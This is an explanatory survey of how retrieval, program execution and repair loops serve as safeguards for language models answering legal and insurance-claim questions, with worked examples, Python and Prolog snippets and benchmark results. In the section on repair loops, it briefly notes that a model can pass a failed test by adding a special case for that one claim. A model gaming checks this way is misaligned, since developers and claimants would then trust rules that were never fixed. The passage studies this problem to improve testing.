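# Retrieval, Program Execution and Repair Loops as Safeguards for Language Models in Law and Insurance Claims

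## How retrieval, execution and repair change what a model answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its numerical weights until it predicts well which token comes next in a very large body of text, and the weights then stay fixed. Lawyers, insurers and members of the public ask these models questions whose answers depend on a governing text, such as which article of a criminal code fits the facts or whether an insurance policy covers a treatment. A wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, so developers have added safeguards.

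Retrieval means searching a collection of documents before the model answers and giving it the passages found. Execution means having the model write the rule as a program, which a computer runs to reach the verdict. Repair means sending an error message or a failed check back to the model so that it can correct its output. Some systems combine all three. *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (2026) describes one in which the model plans its work as a short program whose steps are searches and answers. When the program fails to run, the model receives the error and revises the plan.

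An invented clause from a health policy shows what each safeguard changes:

> 4.2 The plan pays for a scan of the spine if a doctor ordered it and 30 days of physiotherapy failed, unless an emergency symptom is present.

The word "unless" is ambiguous. The sensible reading is that an emergency waives the physiotherapy requirement but not the need for a doctor's order. Read literally, the sentence could also mean that an emergency removes cover, which would be absurd. Suppose a woman with back pain has had 12 days of physiotherapy without relief when she loses control of her bladder, which the policy lists as an emergency symptom. If her doctor orders a scan, the insurer should pay for it.

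### Answering from training alone

A model given these facts without the policy has to answer closed-book, from its training alone. It might reply that the insurer will refuse, because health plans require six weeks of conservative treatment before a scan. This plan has no such rule, though some other plan may well have one.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty of answering from training alone with the year of a court decision. A model has seen *Brown v. Board of Education* discussed many times, but its training text may hold little or nothing about an obscure case, and it can still produce a realistic-looking year. A private insurance policy is more obscure than any reported case. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists outdated law as another problem, alongside fabricated citations. The law changes after training ends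 while the model's weights stay fixed, and a reader cannot easily trace an outdated conclusion to its origin.

The six-week requirement is an invented rule, which is what most people mean by hallucination. A model can also misapply a real rule. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on questions about real credit card agreements, describes two forms of this mistake. In one, the model finds the right concept but uses the wrong contractual rule, such as applying the interest rate for purchases to cash advances that have their own rate. In the other, the calculation looks reasonable but ignores an "if" or an "only when". A model that recites clause 4.2 correctly, counts 12 days of physiotherapy and refuses the claim has made the second mistake.

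The remaining failure is brittleness, in which a model changes its answer when an irrelevant detail changes, or keeps its answer when a material fact changes. It shows only when the model is asked about more than one version of a case. For example, the verdict may flip when the claimant is described as rich in one version of the file and poor in the other. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates edits that should not affect a verdict, such as a paraphrase or a change in the defendant's wealth, from edits that should, such as a change from intent to negligence. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) uses a cruder edit, placing a multiple-choice legal question between blocks of irrelevant scenic description. This imitates people without a lawyer, who often include facts of no legal importance.

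### The two tasks

Most of the relevant experiments set a model one of two tasks. In legal judgment prediction, the model reads a description of the facts of a case and predicts what the court decided. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual labels as the applicable law articles, the charges and the prison term. For the prison term, *VERDICT* (2026) asks the model to choose among ten intervals, while *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares the predicted number of months with the actual number. Chen and colleagues ask for the statute, the clause within it, the penalty and an explanation. Predictions are scored against the court's actual decision, but judges have discretion over sentences, so a prediction that misses by four months may still be lawful.

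*InsClaimBench* (2026), a test set for motor, property and health insurance, defines claim adjudication as the whole process from a complete claim file to the amount owed. The process requires three judgments: whether the contract and the claimant qualify, what happened and what caused the loss, and whether the policy's terms cover that loss and no exclusion applies. A claim is paid only if it passes all three. These judgments rest on "atomic rules", small propositions that are true or false on the evidence, such as "the event falls within the waiting period".

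A model can correctly find a claim payable and still get the amount wrong. In a worked example from *InsClaimBench*, a patient submits a medical bill of 24,000 yuan. The policy excludes 2,000 of this and other compensation has already covered 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The plan reimburses the first 10,000 at 50% and the rest in full, so it owes 5,000 plus 2,000, or 7,000 yuan, if that much remains under the policy limit.

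### Retrieval, step by step

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, built a searchable index of them, and added the best-matching passages to each question before the model answered. The system stored knowledge in both the model's weights and the index, and an editor could replace the index without retraining the model. They trained the search component and the model together. Simpler set-ups leave the model unchanged and change only its prompt, the text it receives.

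Retrieval starts by splitting documents into pieces short enough for a search engine to match closely to a question. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026) uses chunks of at most 500 tokens, with a 10% overlap between neighbours so that text at a boundary appears in both. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, use 500-character chunks with no overlap as their baseline and split at natural breaks such as paragraphs. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-DC*, also split Chinese legal documents between articles, which keeps each provision whole.

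Splitting the text in the wrong place is especially harmful for a clause like 4.2. If the chunk ends after "physiotherapy failed", the model receives a grammatical sentence that reads as a complete rule, with no sign that an exception followed. Even an intact clause may not be enough because, as Reuter and colleagues point out, an exception can depend on definitions much earlier in the document. The list of emergency symptoms, for example, could appear thirty pages before the clause that uses it.

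Next the system makes the chunks searchable. Keyword search ranks a chunk by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the chunk's length. Vector search relies on embeddings. A second, smaller model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, 1,024 of them for one model in the Nepali study, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question *q* in the same way and compares it with each chunk *d*, commonly by cosine similarity:

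cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Vector search can match "MRI" with "scan of the spine" even though the two phrases share no words. Keyword search works better for a clause number or a defined term that must match exactly. Many systems run both and merge the results.

The system then keeps the *k* best chunks, often five or ten. It may first apply a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each chunk together and reorders the candidates. Li and colleagues measure this stage on its own with Recall@K, the share of questions for which the right passage is among the first K results. Reuter and colleagues measure the share of retrieved chunks that come from the wrong document. Insurance policies and contracts repeat the same boilerplate, so a clause from another customer's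 plan can look like a perfect match. Reuter and colleagues therefore put a summary of the whole document, about 150 characters long, in front of every chunk before indexing it.

Similarity of wording is also a poor guide to whether a text legally applies. Magesh and colleagues note that the applicable rule depends on place and date, and that a special rule may displace a general one. A retriever that ranks texts by similarity would score last year's edition of an insurance policy as high as this year's.

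Finally, the chunks go into the prompt with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. Given clause 4.2 and the definitions, the model can now answer that the insurer pays, because a doctor ordered the scan and loss of bladder control is an emergency symptom. It can also cite both provisions, so a claims handler can check the answer in a minute. But Magesh and colleagues warn that a model trained on far more text about a general rule may follow its training over the retrieved passage. It would then apply the six-week requirement again and cite clause 4.2 as the source.

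A correct answer is *grounded* if its key statements cite valid and relevant legal sources, *ungrounded* if they have no citation, and *misgrounded* if the cited source does not support them. Under these definitions, an answer is a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Companies selling legal tools have used the word more narrowly, sometimes only for a case or statute that does not exist. A product can be free of hallucinations in that sense and still cite real cases that do not support its statements.

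### Writing the rule as a program

Retrieval changes what the model reads and leaves the reasoning to the model. Execution takes part of the reasoning away from it. Formalisation, the translation of a rule or a set of facts into code or logic, turns clause 4.2 into a few lines of Python:

```python
def plan_pays(doctor_ordered, physio_days, physio_failed, emergency):
    physio_done = physio_days >= 30 and physio_failed
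    return doctor_ordered and (physio_done or emergency)

plan_pays(True, 12, True, True)    # True: the insurer pays
```

The first three lines translate the rule and the last one translates the facts of the claim. The computer then runs the code and returns the same verdict for the same inputs, whatever the file contains about the claimant's wealth. Execution can guarantee only that the verdict follows from the code. The model, or less often a person, still has to read "she could not hold her urine" in a nurse's note and enter `True` for an emergency.

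Systems differ in how much they formalise. Hiray and colleagues have the model write a new program for each question instead of a paragraph of reasoning, a method called program-of-thought. *Law And Order* (2026) formalises tax rules once, as a set of functions that compute the cells of a tax form, and reuses them for any taxpayer. It works from the official instructions to taxpayers because they need less interpretation than the statutes.

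Other systems use a solver for the logic, a general program that works out what follows from formal rules and facts. Z3, the solver that Chen and colleagues use, determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. To settle the scan claim, one would give Z3 clause 4.2, the facts, and the statement "the plan does not pay". Z3 would determine that these cannot all be true, so the plan must pay. In Chen and colleagues' system, one model instance argues as prosecutor and another as defence counsel. Each extracts facts and proposes statutes, and Z3 checks which statutes' conditions are met.

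Exceptions are where such translations tend to need the most thought. *InsClaimBench* writes an exclusion as four separate conditions: it blocks payment only if the excluded circumstance is present, has the required connection to the loss, is legally effective, and no exception restores the cover. Drop the last condition and the formula still looks complete. The same can happen to the scan clause, as four test claims show:

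| Claim | Correct program | Exception left out | Exception applied to the whole clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, 35 failed days, no emergency | pay | pay | pay |
| Ordered, 12 failed days, no emergency | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Ordered, 12 failed days, emergency | pay | **refuse** | pay |
| Not ordered, no physiotherapy, emergency | refuse | refuse | **pay** |

The program behind the last column ends with `(doctor_ordered and physio_done) or emergency`. It differs from the correct one only in the position of a bracket, but it pays for emergency scans that no doctor ordered. Both faulty programs run without an error message, so their faults are called silent errors. Validation by execution accepts a program if it runs and passes stated checks, so it catches a silent error only when a check covers a case the program gets wrong.

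### The repair loop

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann et al., 2026) defines a repair loop for software, and the definition applies directly to law and insurance claims. The model generates an output and an automatic check tests it. If the check fails, the model receives the failure and tries again, until the output passes or the system reaches a set number of rounds. Without that limit, the loop could run forever or alternate between faults as each correction introduces a new one.

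Suppose the model's first attempt at the scan program uses `emergency_symptom` without defining it. Python stops with an error, and the system sends the error message and the code back to the model. The second attempt runs but omits the exception, so it refuses the third claim in the table, where the expected verdict is "pay". The system sends that mismatch back too. The third attempt restores the exception. If it puts the bracket in the wrong place, the checks catch the mistake only if they include the fourth claim. Otherwise, the loop ends in apparent success and the insurer has a faulty program.

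The source of the feedback therefore matters. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) distinguishes loops in which an external check returns a diagnostic log from loops in which the critic is another model, or the same model in a different role. A critic can object to a misreading that no test covers, but it can also misread the text in the same way. External checks vary in strength. An error message shows only that the code does not run. *Law And Order* compares the computed values, cell by cell, with a separately generated set of tax returns and repeats the correction until every cell matches. In the system of Chen and colleagues, Z3 returns the facts and conditions that contradict each other, and the models then go back to the case text or correct the formal rule.

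### How studies score the answers

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference answer. It can overstate a model's ability when one label dominates. If an insurer pays 80% of claims, for example, a program that always answers "pay" is 80% accurate. Studies of judgment prediction therefore often report macro-F1 as well. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of cases given that label that actually have it) with recall (the share of cases with that label that the model identifies). Macro-F1 averages these scores across labels, so a rare charge counts as much as a common one.

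Exact match is stricter than ordinary accuracy, and it has two meanings. Lewis and colleagues use it for a short answer that matches the reference text. In *InsClaimBench*, it means that the model judges every atomic rule in a claim correctly. A model that judges each rule correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get every rule right in only about 36% of claims with 20 rules.

For prison terms, closeness counts. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* uses a score based on the logarithm of the months:

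score = 1 − |log(predicted + 1) − log(actual + 1)| / log 216

Predicting 24 months when the actual sentence is 36 months scores about 0.93. Because the score uses a logarithm, a one-year error lowers it more for a short sentence than for a long one.

A system may also abstain. Coverage here means the share of cases in which the system gives a verdict, not insurance cover. If a system answers 80 claims out of 100 and gets 72 right, its coverage is 80%, its accuracy on the claims it answered is 90%, and its accuracy over all claims is 72%. If a study reports only the 90%, readers may mistake the system's caution for skill. Studies also treat abstentions differently. The prison-term score gives zero to a response with no readable duration, whereas Magesh and colleagues put refusals in a separate "incomplete" category, along with correct answers that lack citations.

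Errors also differ in severity and in whom they harm. Paying 6,900 yuan when 7,000 was due is a smaller error than refusing the claim, which reverses the verdict. A wrongful refusal harms the claimant and a wrongful payment harms the insurer, so a single error rate doesn't show who was harmed. A model can also reach the right verdict on the wrong grounds. *InsClaimBench* counts these cases separately, as correct final decisions with at least one atomic rule misjudged.

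Tests that alter the facts need measures that compare each case before and after the edit. Invariance is the share of these pairs in which the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it. A model that denies every claim has perfect invariance, so *InsClaimBench* also reports pair correctness, which requires the right answer both before and after the edit.

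## What retrieval and execution can guarantee in principle

How much retrieval helps depends on how often the search finds the governing rule and on what the model does when it doesn't. Let *r* be the chance that the retrieved passages include the governing rule. Let *a* be the model's accuracy when they include it, and *b* its accuracy when they don't. Every question falls into one group or the other, so

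accuracy = *r* · *a* + (1 − *r*) · *b*

Suppose *r* is 0.85, *a* is 0.90 and *b* is 0.30. Out of 1,000 questions, the search finds the rule for 850, and the model answers 765 of those correctly. The search misses the rule for the other 150, and the model answers 45 of those correctly. That makes 810 correct answers, or 81%.

| Improvement | What might bring it about | What moves in the formula | New accuracy |
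|---|---|---|---|
| *r* from 0.85 to 0.95 | better chunking, a reranker | questions pass from the second term to the first | 87% |
| *a* from 0.90 to 0.95 | a model that reads clauses more carefully | the first term, *r* · *a* | 85% |
| *b* from 0.30 to 0.50 | a model that learned more law in training | the second term, (1 − *r*) · *b* | 84% |

Each extra point of *r* adds *a* − *b* points of accuracy, here 0.6. Even with a perfect search, this system would reach only 90%, because the model still misreads one rule in ten. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in the leading models of 2024, which gave some wrong answers even when the retrieved text contained enough information. When the text did not contain enough, the models were still right 35–62% of the time, but they often answered wrongly when they should have abstained.

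*b* can be far lower than closed-book accuracy, because a model that receives useless passages may not fall back on its training. *In RAG We Trust* (Fasolino, 2026) reports tests of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which answered correctly 83.7% of the time with no passages. When it was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined every question, so *b* was zero. With properly retrieved passages it scored 77.6%, still below its closed-book score. The test had only 37 distinct questions, all about well-known subjects, and the closed-book runs necessarily used a different instruction. Declining is much better than inventing a clause, but the formula counts both as failures.

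Whether a system should retrieve at all can depend on *b*. *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that *b* is zero and concludes that a system should search only when *r* · *a* exceeds closed-book accuracy. In the illustration *r* · *a* is 76.5%, so by this rule a model that is right 80% of the time unaided should skip the search. With *b* restored to 0.30, however, retrieval is slightly more accurate, at 81%. The paper's system decides question by question, searching when the model assigns low probability to its own answer. In law, such a system could skip a search it needs, because a model may be very confident of a rule that the legislature has since repealed.

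The formula also treats *a* and *b* as fixed while *r* changes, and in practice they move together. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, tested search models on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. With a better embedding model, the search found the expected passage for 86% of questions instead of 52%, and correct answers rose from 76.5% to 94%. That is about half a point of accuracy for each point of retrieval, which is a plausible value for *a* − *b*. But fitting the formula to both results gives an *a* slightly above 1, which is impossible. The likeliest explanation is that a search can miss the expected passage and still return another one that answers the question, and that the better search did so more often. (Butler and Butler belong to Isaacus, the company that makes the better embedding model.)

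Many legal questions need more than one provision. The scan claim needs both clause 4.2 and the list of emergency symptoms. If the search independently finds each with probability 0.85, it finds both only 72% of the time, and accuracy in the illustration drops from 81% to 73%. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that when each text is represented by a single fixed-length list of numbers, some document collections contain combinations that no question can retrieve as the top results. The proof doesn't identify which combinations will fail, and it doesn't cover systems that store several lists per text.

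### Hierarchy, time and provenance

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026) argues that similarity search can return genuine legal text on exactly the right topic that is not the governing rule. A provision's legal force depends on its place in the document, the date, and the official acts behind it, and similarity of wording measures none of these. De Martim works at Brazil's Federal Senate and takes the examples from the Brazilian constitution.

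Article 150 shows the problem of hierarchy. It prevents public authorities from taxing certain bodies, and one of its sub-items names some of them: religious entities and temples, together with their charities. A user who asks whether religious organisations are exempt from tax may get only this sub-item back, without the prohibition or any mention of tax, which appear in the article's opening clause and in the item between that clause and the sub-item. The sub-item depends on the opening clause for most of its meaning, but vector similarity can't represent this one-way dependence because the score between two passages is the same in either direction.

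Larger chunks help, but not when the missing condition is in a different article. Hiray and colleagues found this problem with credit card agreements. The retrieved excerpts left out conditions, exceptions and links between sections, and models given these excerpts were slightly less accurate than models given the whole agreement.

An amendment in 2000 added housing to the social rights listed in Article 6 of the constitution, so the list did not include housing in 1999. The versions before and after the amendment share nearly all their words, so a similarity search has trouble telling them apart, as it does with two editions of an insurance policy. Storing every law ever passed isn't enough, because an amending law usually gives only the new wording. Someone has to apply the amendments in sequence to reconstruct the text as it stood on a given day.

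Provenance is the chain of official acts that gives a text its present force. For Article 6 of Brazil's Constitution, the chain includes the amendment of 2000, which a lawyer relying on the right to housing may have to cite. The chain matters even more for the presumption of innocence in Article 5, whose wording has not changed since 1988. In 1991 Brazil's Supreme Court allowed imprisonment after a conviction on appeal. In 2009 it began to require a final judgment first. It returned to the earlier position in 2016 and restored the 2009 rule in 2019. A similarity search may return all four rulings without showing which one a court would follow today.

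De Martim's argument is about guarantees, and he reports no measurements of how often real systems fail in these ways. Some of the failures have simple partial fixes. An index that stored each version of Article 6 with its dates, and filtered by date before ranking, would answer the housing question correctly. But the usual measures of retrieval can miss the problem. Joren and colleagues, for example, count a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a wrong one, so today's Article 6 would count as sufficient for a question about 1999.

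### Dated lookup and its costs

De Martim proposes that the system stop relying on similarity once it has identified the provision it needs. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025), an earlier specification by de Martim, describes how this works. Given a question about housing in 1999, the language model first turns it into a plan. A similarity search proposes candidate provisions, and the model selects the identifier for Article 6. Fixed functions in ordinary software then retrieve the law. One takes the identifier and a date and returns the text in force on that day, which does not mention housing. Others return the clauses that govern the article and the act that produced that version. The model then writes the answer in prose. The same identifier and date always give the same text, as long as the database has not changed, and a log records every step.

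De Martim has the model call fixed functions instead of writing its own database queries. Model-written queries would be simpler, but one that fails to exclude repealed versions will still run and return plausible law. With fixed functions, the programmer writes the date logic once. That logic needs two kinds of date, since a law may enter the official record in March and take effect in June, or apply to events that happened before it passed. A database with one date per provision will answer most questions correctly but get these cases wrong.

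The model can still choose the wrong provision, or retrieve the right text and fail to check for a later ruling. It can also misdescribe what the functions returned. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the database. Legal experts have to divide each document into its parts, record every amendment and keep the records current, and much of this work has to be repeated for each new jurisdiction. Some changes are hard to record because a new law may conflict with an old one without expressly repealing it, and a person then has to decide what remains in force.

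A system built this way also has to refuse questions its records don't cover, whereas a similarity search would return something. That seems a good trade for a claim that depends on the policy wording in force on the day of an accident, but it is a poor one for a lawyer exploring an unfamiliar field. Dated lookup should raise *r* for the questions it covers and turn many of the remaining misses into explicit refusals, but de Martim's specification includes no benchmark results. Dated lookup does little for *a*, because the model still has to apply the retrieved rule.

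### What a successful run proves

Execution targets *a*. When the scan program from the previous section returns `True`, and assuming Python itself works correctly, the code is valid Python and the verdict follows from the encoded rule and facts. Logicians call such an inference *valid*. The run gives no evidence that the program is *faithful*, meaning that the encoded rule matches clause 4.2 and the encoded facts match the claim. It also gives only partial assurance about the code, because Python reports an undefined name only when it reaches the line that uses it. A fault can therefore remain for years in a branch that no claim has triggered.

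The founding case for this approach is from the 1980s. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of a 1981 statute into rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help. A working part of it, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent was a citizen or settled there. In modern Prolog, a simplified version looks like this:

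```prolog
citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X, Date),
    after_commencement(Date),
    parent(P, X),
    citizen_or_settled(P, Date).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To show that Peter is a citizen, it checks each condition in turn, using other rules, stored data or the user's answers. The user could ask why the program needed a fact and how it had reached its conclusion. This made each conclusion easy to trace, which is still one of the best reasons to run rules as code.

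Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove their program faithful to the statute. A mathematician can derive theorems rigorously from axioms, they wrote, but "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". A statute is written in English, so there is nothing formal to check the program against. They worked by trial and error. Their early rules treated parenthood as a permanent fact, but under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents later marry. Since the Act counted a man as the father only of his legitimate children, parenthood needed a date, and they had to revise every rule that used it. The early rules had looked like a fair translation of section 1, which suggests that nobody can certify a clause as faithful without reading the rest of the document.

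### Exceptions, vague terms and missing facts

Statutes often state a general rule and list its exceptions elsewhere. Sergot and colleagues handled most of these exceptions with *negation as failure*, which means the program assumes that an exception does not apply if it fails to prove that it does. This is reasonable when the program has all the relevant information, but when facts are missing, the program can rule out an exception that actually applies.

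The method gave the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), the law treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows the contrary. If the parents are unknown, a program that treats every "not" as failure to prove cannot show that the child has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the child has none. It then takes this conclusion as proof of the contrary and denies citizenship. Each step is valid, but the result is the opposite of what the Act intends. Sergot and colleagues repaired the rule by requiring the program to identify both parents and establish that neither qualified before it could apply the exception. The work also exposed a gap in the Act, which had no provision for parents who turn up later and are found not to qualify.

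Vague terms are a separate problem. The Act refers to "good character" without defining it, and logic can't supply a definition. The 1986 approach was to give a conditional answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, or to leave the judgment to the user. The program also left out case law, none of which existed when the team began. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a later assessment by a research project on law and computing, objects that only courts and tribunals can settle the meaning of such terms authoritatively, and a user's guess may differ from theirs. When a language model fills in `good_character = True` from a case file, that value is the same kind of guess, and the reader may never learn that it is one.

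Missing facts are easier to handle if the program can prompt a user for them, as the 1986 program did. When a language model turns a claim file into code in one pass, there is often nobody to supply them. Suppose the file does not record whether the woman with back pain had an emergency symptom. If the model enters `False`, the scan program refuses her claim. If it enters `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, the program returns `None`, and any later code that treats this as "not true" also refuses her claim.

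A better option is to leave unspecified whether there was an emergency and have the Z3 solver test whether the plan could pay and whether it could refuse. If both are possible, the verdict depends on the missing fact, and the system can abstain and ask for it. This works only if the model leaves the fact blank, because Z3 will also return a definite verdict if the model fills in a plausible guess.

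Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples of silent errors that got past a careful reader. In one test, a January 2024 version of GPT-4 translated three of four statements into code that ran but encoded the wrong rule. One translation was meant to order people without a tie, or with blond hair, out of a room, but it ordered everyone out. Three of its four test cases expected that result, so the tests appeared to support it. Another measured the distance between spacecraft along the Earth's surface, so two craft 400 kilometres apart vertically would count as touching. Wiles had accepted all three translations as correct and found the faults only while preparing the paper. Four statements tested on one old model are too small a sample to give an error rate, and newer models will translate better.

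One response is to have experts, not the language model, translate the law into formal rules. In *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications*, Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2025) start from an existing legal expert system written in Prolog and use a language model only to explain its output to lay readers. They acknowledge that such systems still struggle with exceptions and ambiguity, and that keeping them up to date is slow and costly.

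### What a repair loop selects

A repair loop can produce more correct answers and make each answer less trustworthy. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, one for each of 100 claims, and a repair loop works on those that fail to run. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic:

| | Before repair | Added by repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that run | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Programs that run and are right | 54 | 18 | 72 |
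| Silent errors | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Share of running programs that are right | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The repair loop raises the number of correct answers from 54 to 72, but it also raises the share of verdicts that are wrong from one in ten to one in five. This happens whenever the repaired programs are right less often than the ones that ran the first time, which the loop leaves unchanged. Programs that crash at first probably tend to come from the harder clauses, and an error message about an undefined name doesn't show the model that it has also left out one of the clause's exceptions. Because the loop stops as soon as the code runs, it selects for programs that run, whether or not their answers are right.

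Whether repair is worthwhile depends on what would have happened to the 30 claims without it. If a claims handler would have decided them all correctly, repair saves the handler work on 18 claims but gets the other 12 wrong. It is then worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong verdict is less than one and a half times the saving from a correct one. An insurer might accept that for small dental bills, but it is hard to see anyone accepting it for the woman who needs an urgent scan.

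A stronger check changes the result more than extra rounds do. If a set of test claims caught 12 of the 18 silent errors and rejected no correct program, 72 of the remaining 78 programs would be right, or 92%. The system could also send those 12 failures back for repair, but a repaired program can be accepted and still be wrong. In Wiles's test, GPT-4 needed three rounds of human correction on a rule that obliges a secretary to record a manager's duties. The accepted version still imposed the obligation when the person was not a manager, although the model's comment beside that test case gave the right answer. A model can also pass a test it had failed by adding a special case for that one claim. To find out whether repair has fixed the rule, the developer needs test claims that were not used in the repair loop.

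## Tests that change the facts of a case and watch the answer

To measure real error rates, rather than the invented ones in the previous section, researchers alter the facts of cases whose correct answers they know. Chen and colleagues designed LexGuard, their solver-based system for criminal cases, to respond only to changes that matter in law. *InsClaimBench* runs this kind of test on insurance claims, using models from 2026 without a search engine or a solver.

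### Claims with one fact reversed

The benchmark starts from atomic rules, which claims experts and language models extracted from policy terms, insurance law and professional knowledge. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote a short scenario for each rule, with evidence that makes the rule true or false, and joined the scenarios into complete claim files. Experts supplied fixed formulas that turn the true and false labels into a payout decision and an amount. These results serve as the reference answers, so nobody had to adjudicate the finished files.

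For each variant, the generator rewrote the facts behind one rule so that its label reversed, and left unrelated facts alone. For example, in the medical claim from the first section, which paid 7,000 yuan, the treatment falls inside the policy's waiting period, but the policy lifts that period for accidents and an accident caused the treatment. If a variant attributes the treatment to an illness instead, one label changes, the waiting period applies, and the insurer owes nothing. To get both versions right, a model has to detect the new cause, reclassify the event, and reduce the payout to zero without changing its other judgments.

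The full set has 3,780 motor, property and health claims, with 86,656 rule judgments. The claims are grouped into 375 families, each made up of an original claim and its variants. Four claims experts checked about a tenth of the families without seeing the reference answers. They matched the reference on 96.79% of payout decisions, 96.32% of amounts and 93.99% of rule judgments, so the reference answers look sound overall. Experts who judged the same claims disagreed with each other on about one rule in twelve, even though the files were tidy.

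In validation, the experts got every rule right in 92.46% of claims. With about 23 rules per claim, all their mistakes would have to fall in the few remaining claims, with roughly four in five rules wrong in each. A careful reader is unlikely to err that way, so the figure is a poor human baseline for the models' scores on the same measure.

GPT-5.6-Sol helped write the test it took, which might have given it an advantage. As a check, DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote a second set of claims. Switching to that set changed no model's accuracy on any type of insurance by more than 1.09 percentage points.

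### How often six models got the claim right

| Model | Payout decision correct | Same, medical claims only | Decision and amount correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.19% | 69.91% | 64.26% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.05% | 73.51% | 69.72% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.29% | 70.22% | 73.15% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.46% | 71.79% | 69.21% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.64% | 71.79% | 64.88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.23% | 65.05% | 47.54% |

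Even the best of these models gave the wrong verdict on about one claim in five. Three of the six are "Flash" models, which are faster and cheaper, so the table doesn't show the best that AI can do. But an insurer processing thousands of claims a day might choose similar models.

Accuracy falls further when the amount must also be correct to within one yuan or 0.01%, whichever is larger. Kimi-K2.6 leads on verdicts but comes fifth of six when amounts count too, so an insurer that compared models on verdicts alone could pick badly. Medical claims were the hardest type for every model. They average about 17 rules, while motor claims average about 25 and Kimi-K2.6 still scored 86.80% on those, so the number of rules can't explain the difficulty.

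The models did even worse at updating their judgments after a fact changed. Each payout rests on the three judgments described in the first section, which *InsClaimBench* calls modules. When a model had judged a module correctly in the original claim and the correct judgment then changed, its new judgment was wrong in 28.57% to 39.98% of cases, depending on the model. Event and causation was the weakest module for all six models, with accuracy between 70.21% and 75.58%.

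Qwen3.5-27B's apparent consistency comes partly from a tendency to keep its answer even when it should change. When a rule's correct answer stayed the same, the model kept its answer 97.35% of the time, the best figure of the six models. But when the correct answer changed, it changed its answer only 69.66% of the time, the worst figure.

A model can also get the payment right in both versions of a case while missing the change between them. For example, a claim that fails on two grounds still pays nothing after one of them is removed. In 147 pairs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the right amount both times although the correct answer for a module had changed, and in 68.03% of those pairs it misjudged a module whose answer had changed. Conversely, when models had judged every changed rule correctly and had the original amount right, they still got the new amount wrong in 8.69% to 18.89% of pairs.

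### How small errors add up over a claim

On single rules the models look much better. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 95.48% of them correctly, but it got every rule right in only 36.90% of claims. Both figures are the highest of the six models, and the compounding sketched in the first section connects them. Dividing 86,656 judgments by 3,780 claims gives about 23 rules per claim. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 23 right would be

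0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35

or 35%, close to the observed share. The same sum for the other models turns out very differently:

| Model | Single rules correct | All rules correct, if errors were independent | All rules correct, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.48% | 35% | 36.90% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.58% | 28% | 31.96% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85% | 14% | 26.43% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 13% | 15.03% |
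| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.31% | 7% | 14.68% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 4% | 26.51% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the least accurate model on single rules but the third best on whole claims, because its errors cluster. Its faulty claims contain about four errors each, which leaves more claims with none. GPT-5.6-Sol makes fewer than two errors per faulty claim, so its errors affect more claims than their number suggests. Its errors are still not independent, since it misjudged one property rule, whether an expense falls under a contractual exclusion, in 44% of the relevant claims. The independence formula is therefore only a rough guide, and it works poorly for some models.

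Whole-claim accuracy is a demanding standard. If its errors are independent, a model would need 99.8% accuracy on each rule, or about one mistake in 450, to get all 23 rules right in 95% of claims.

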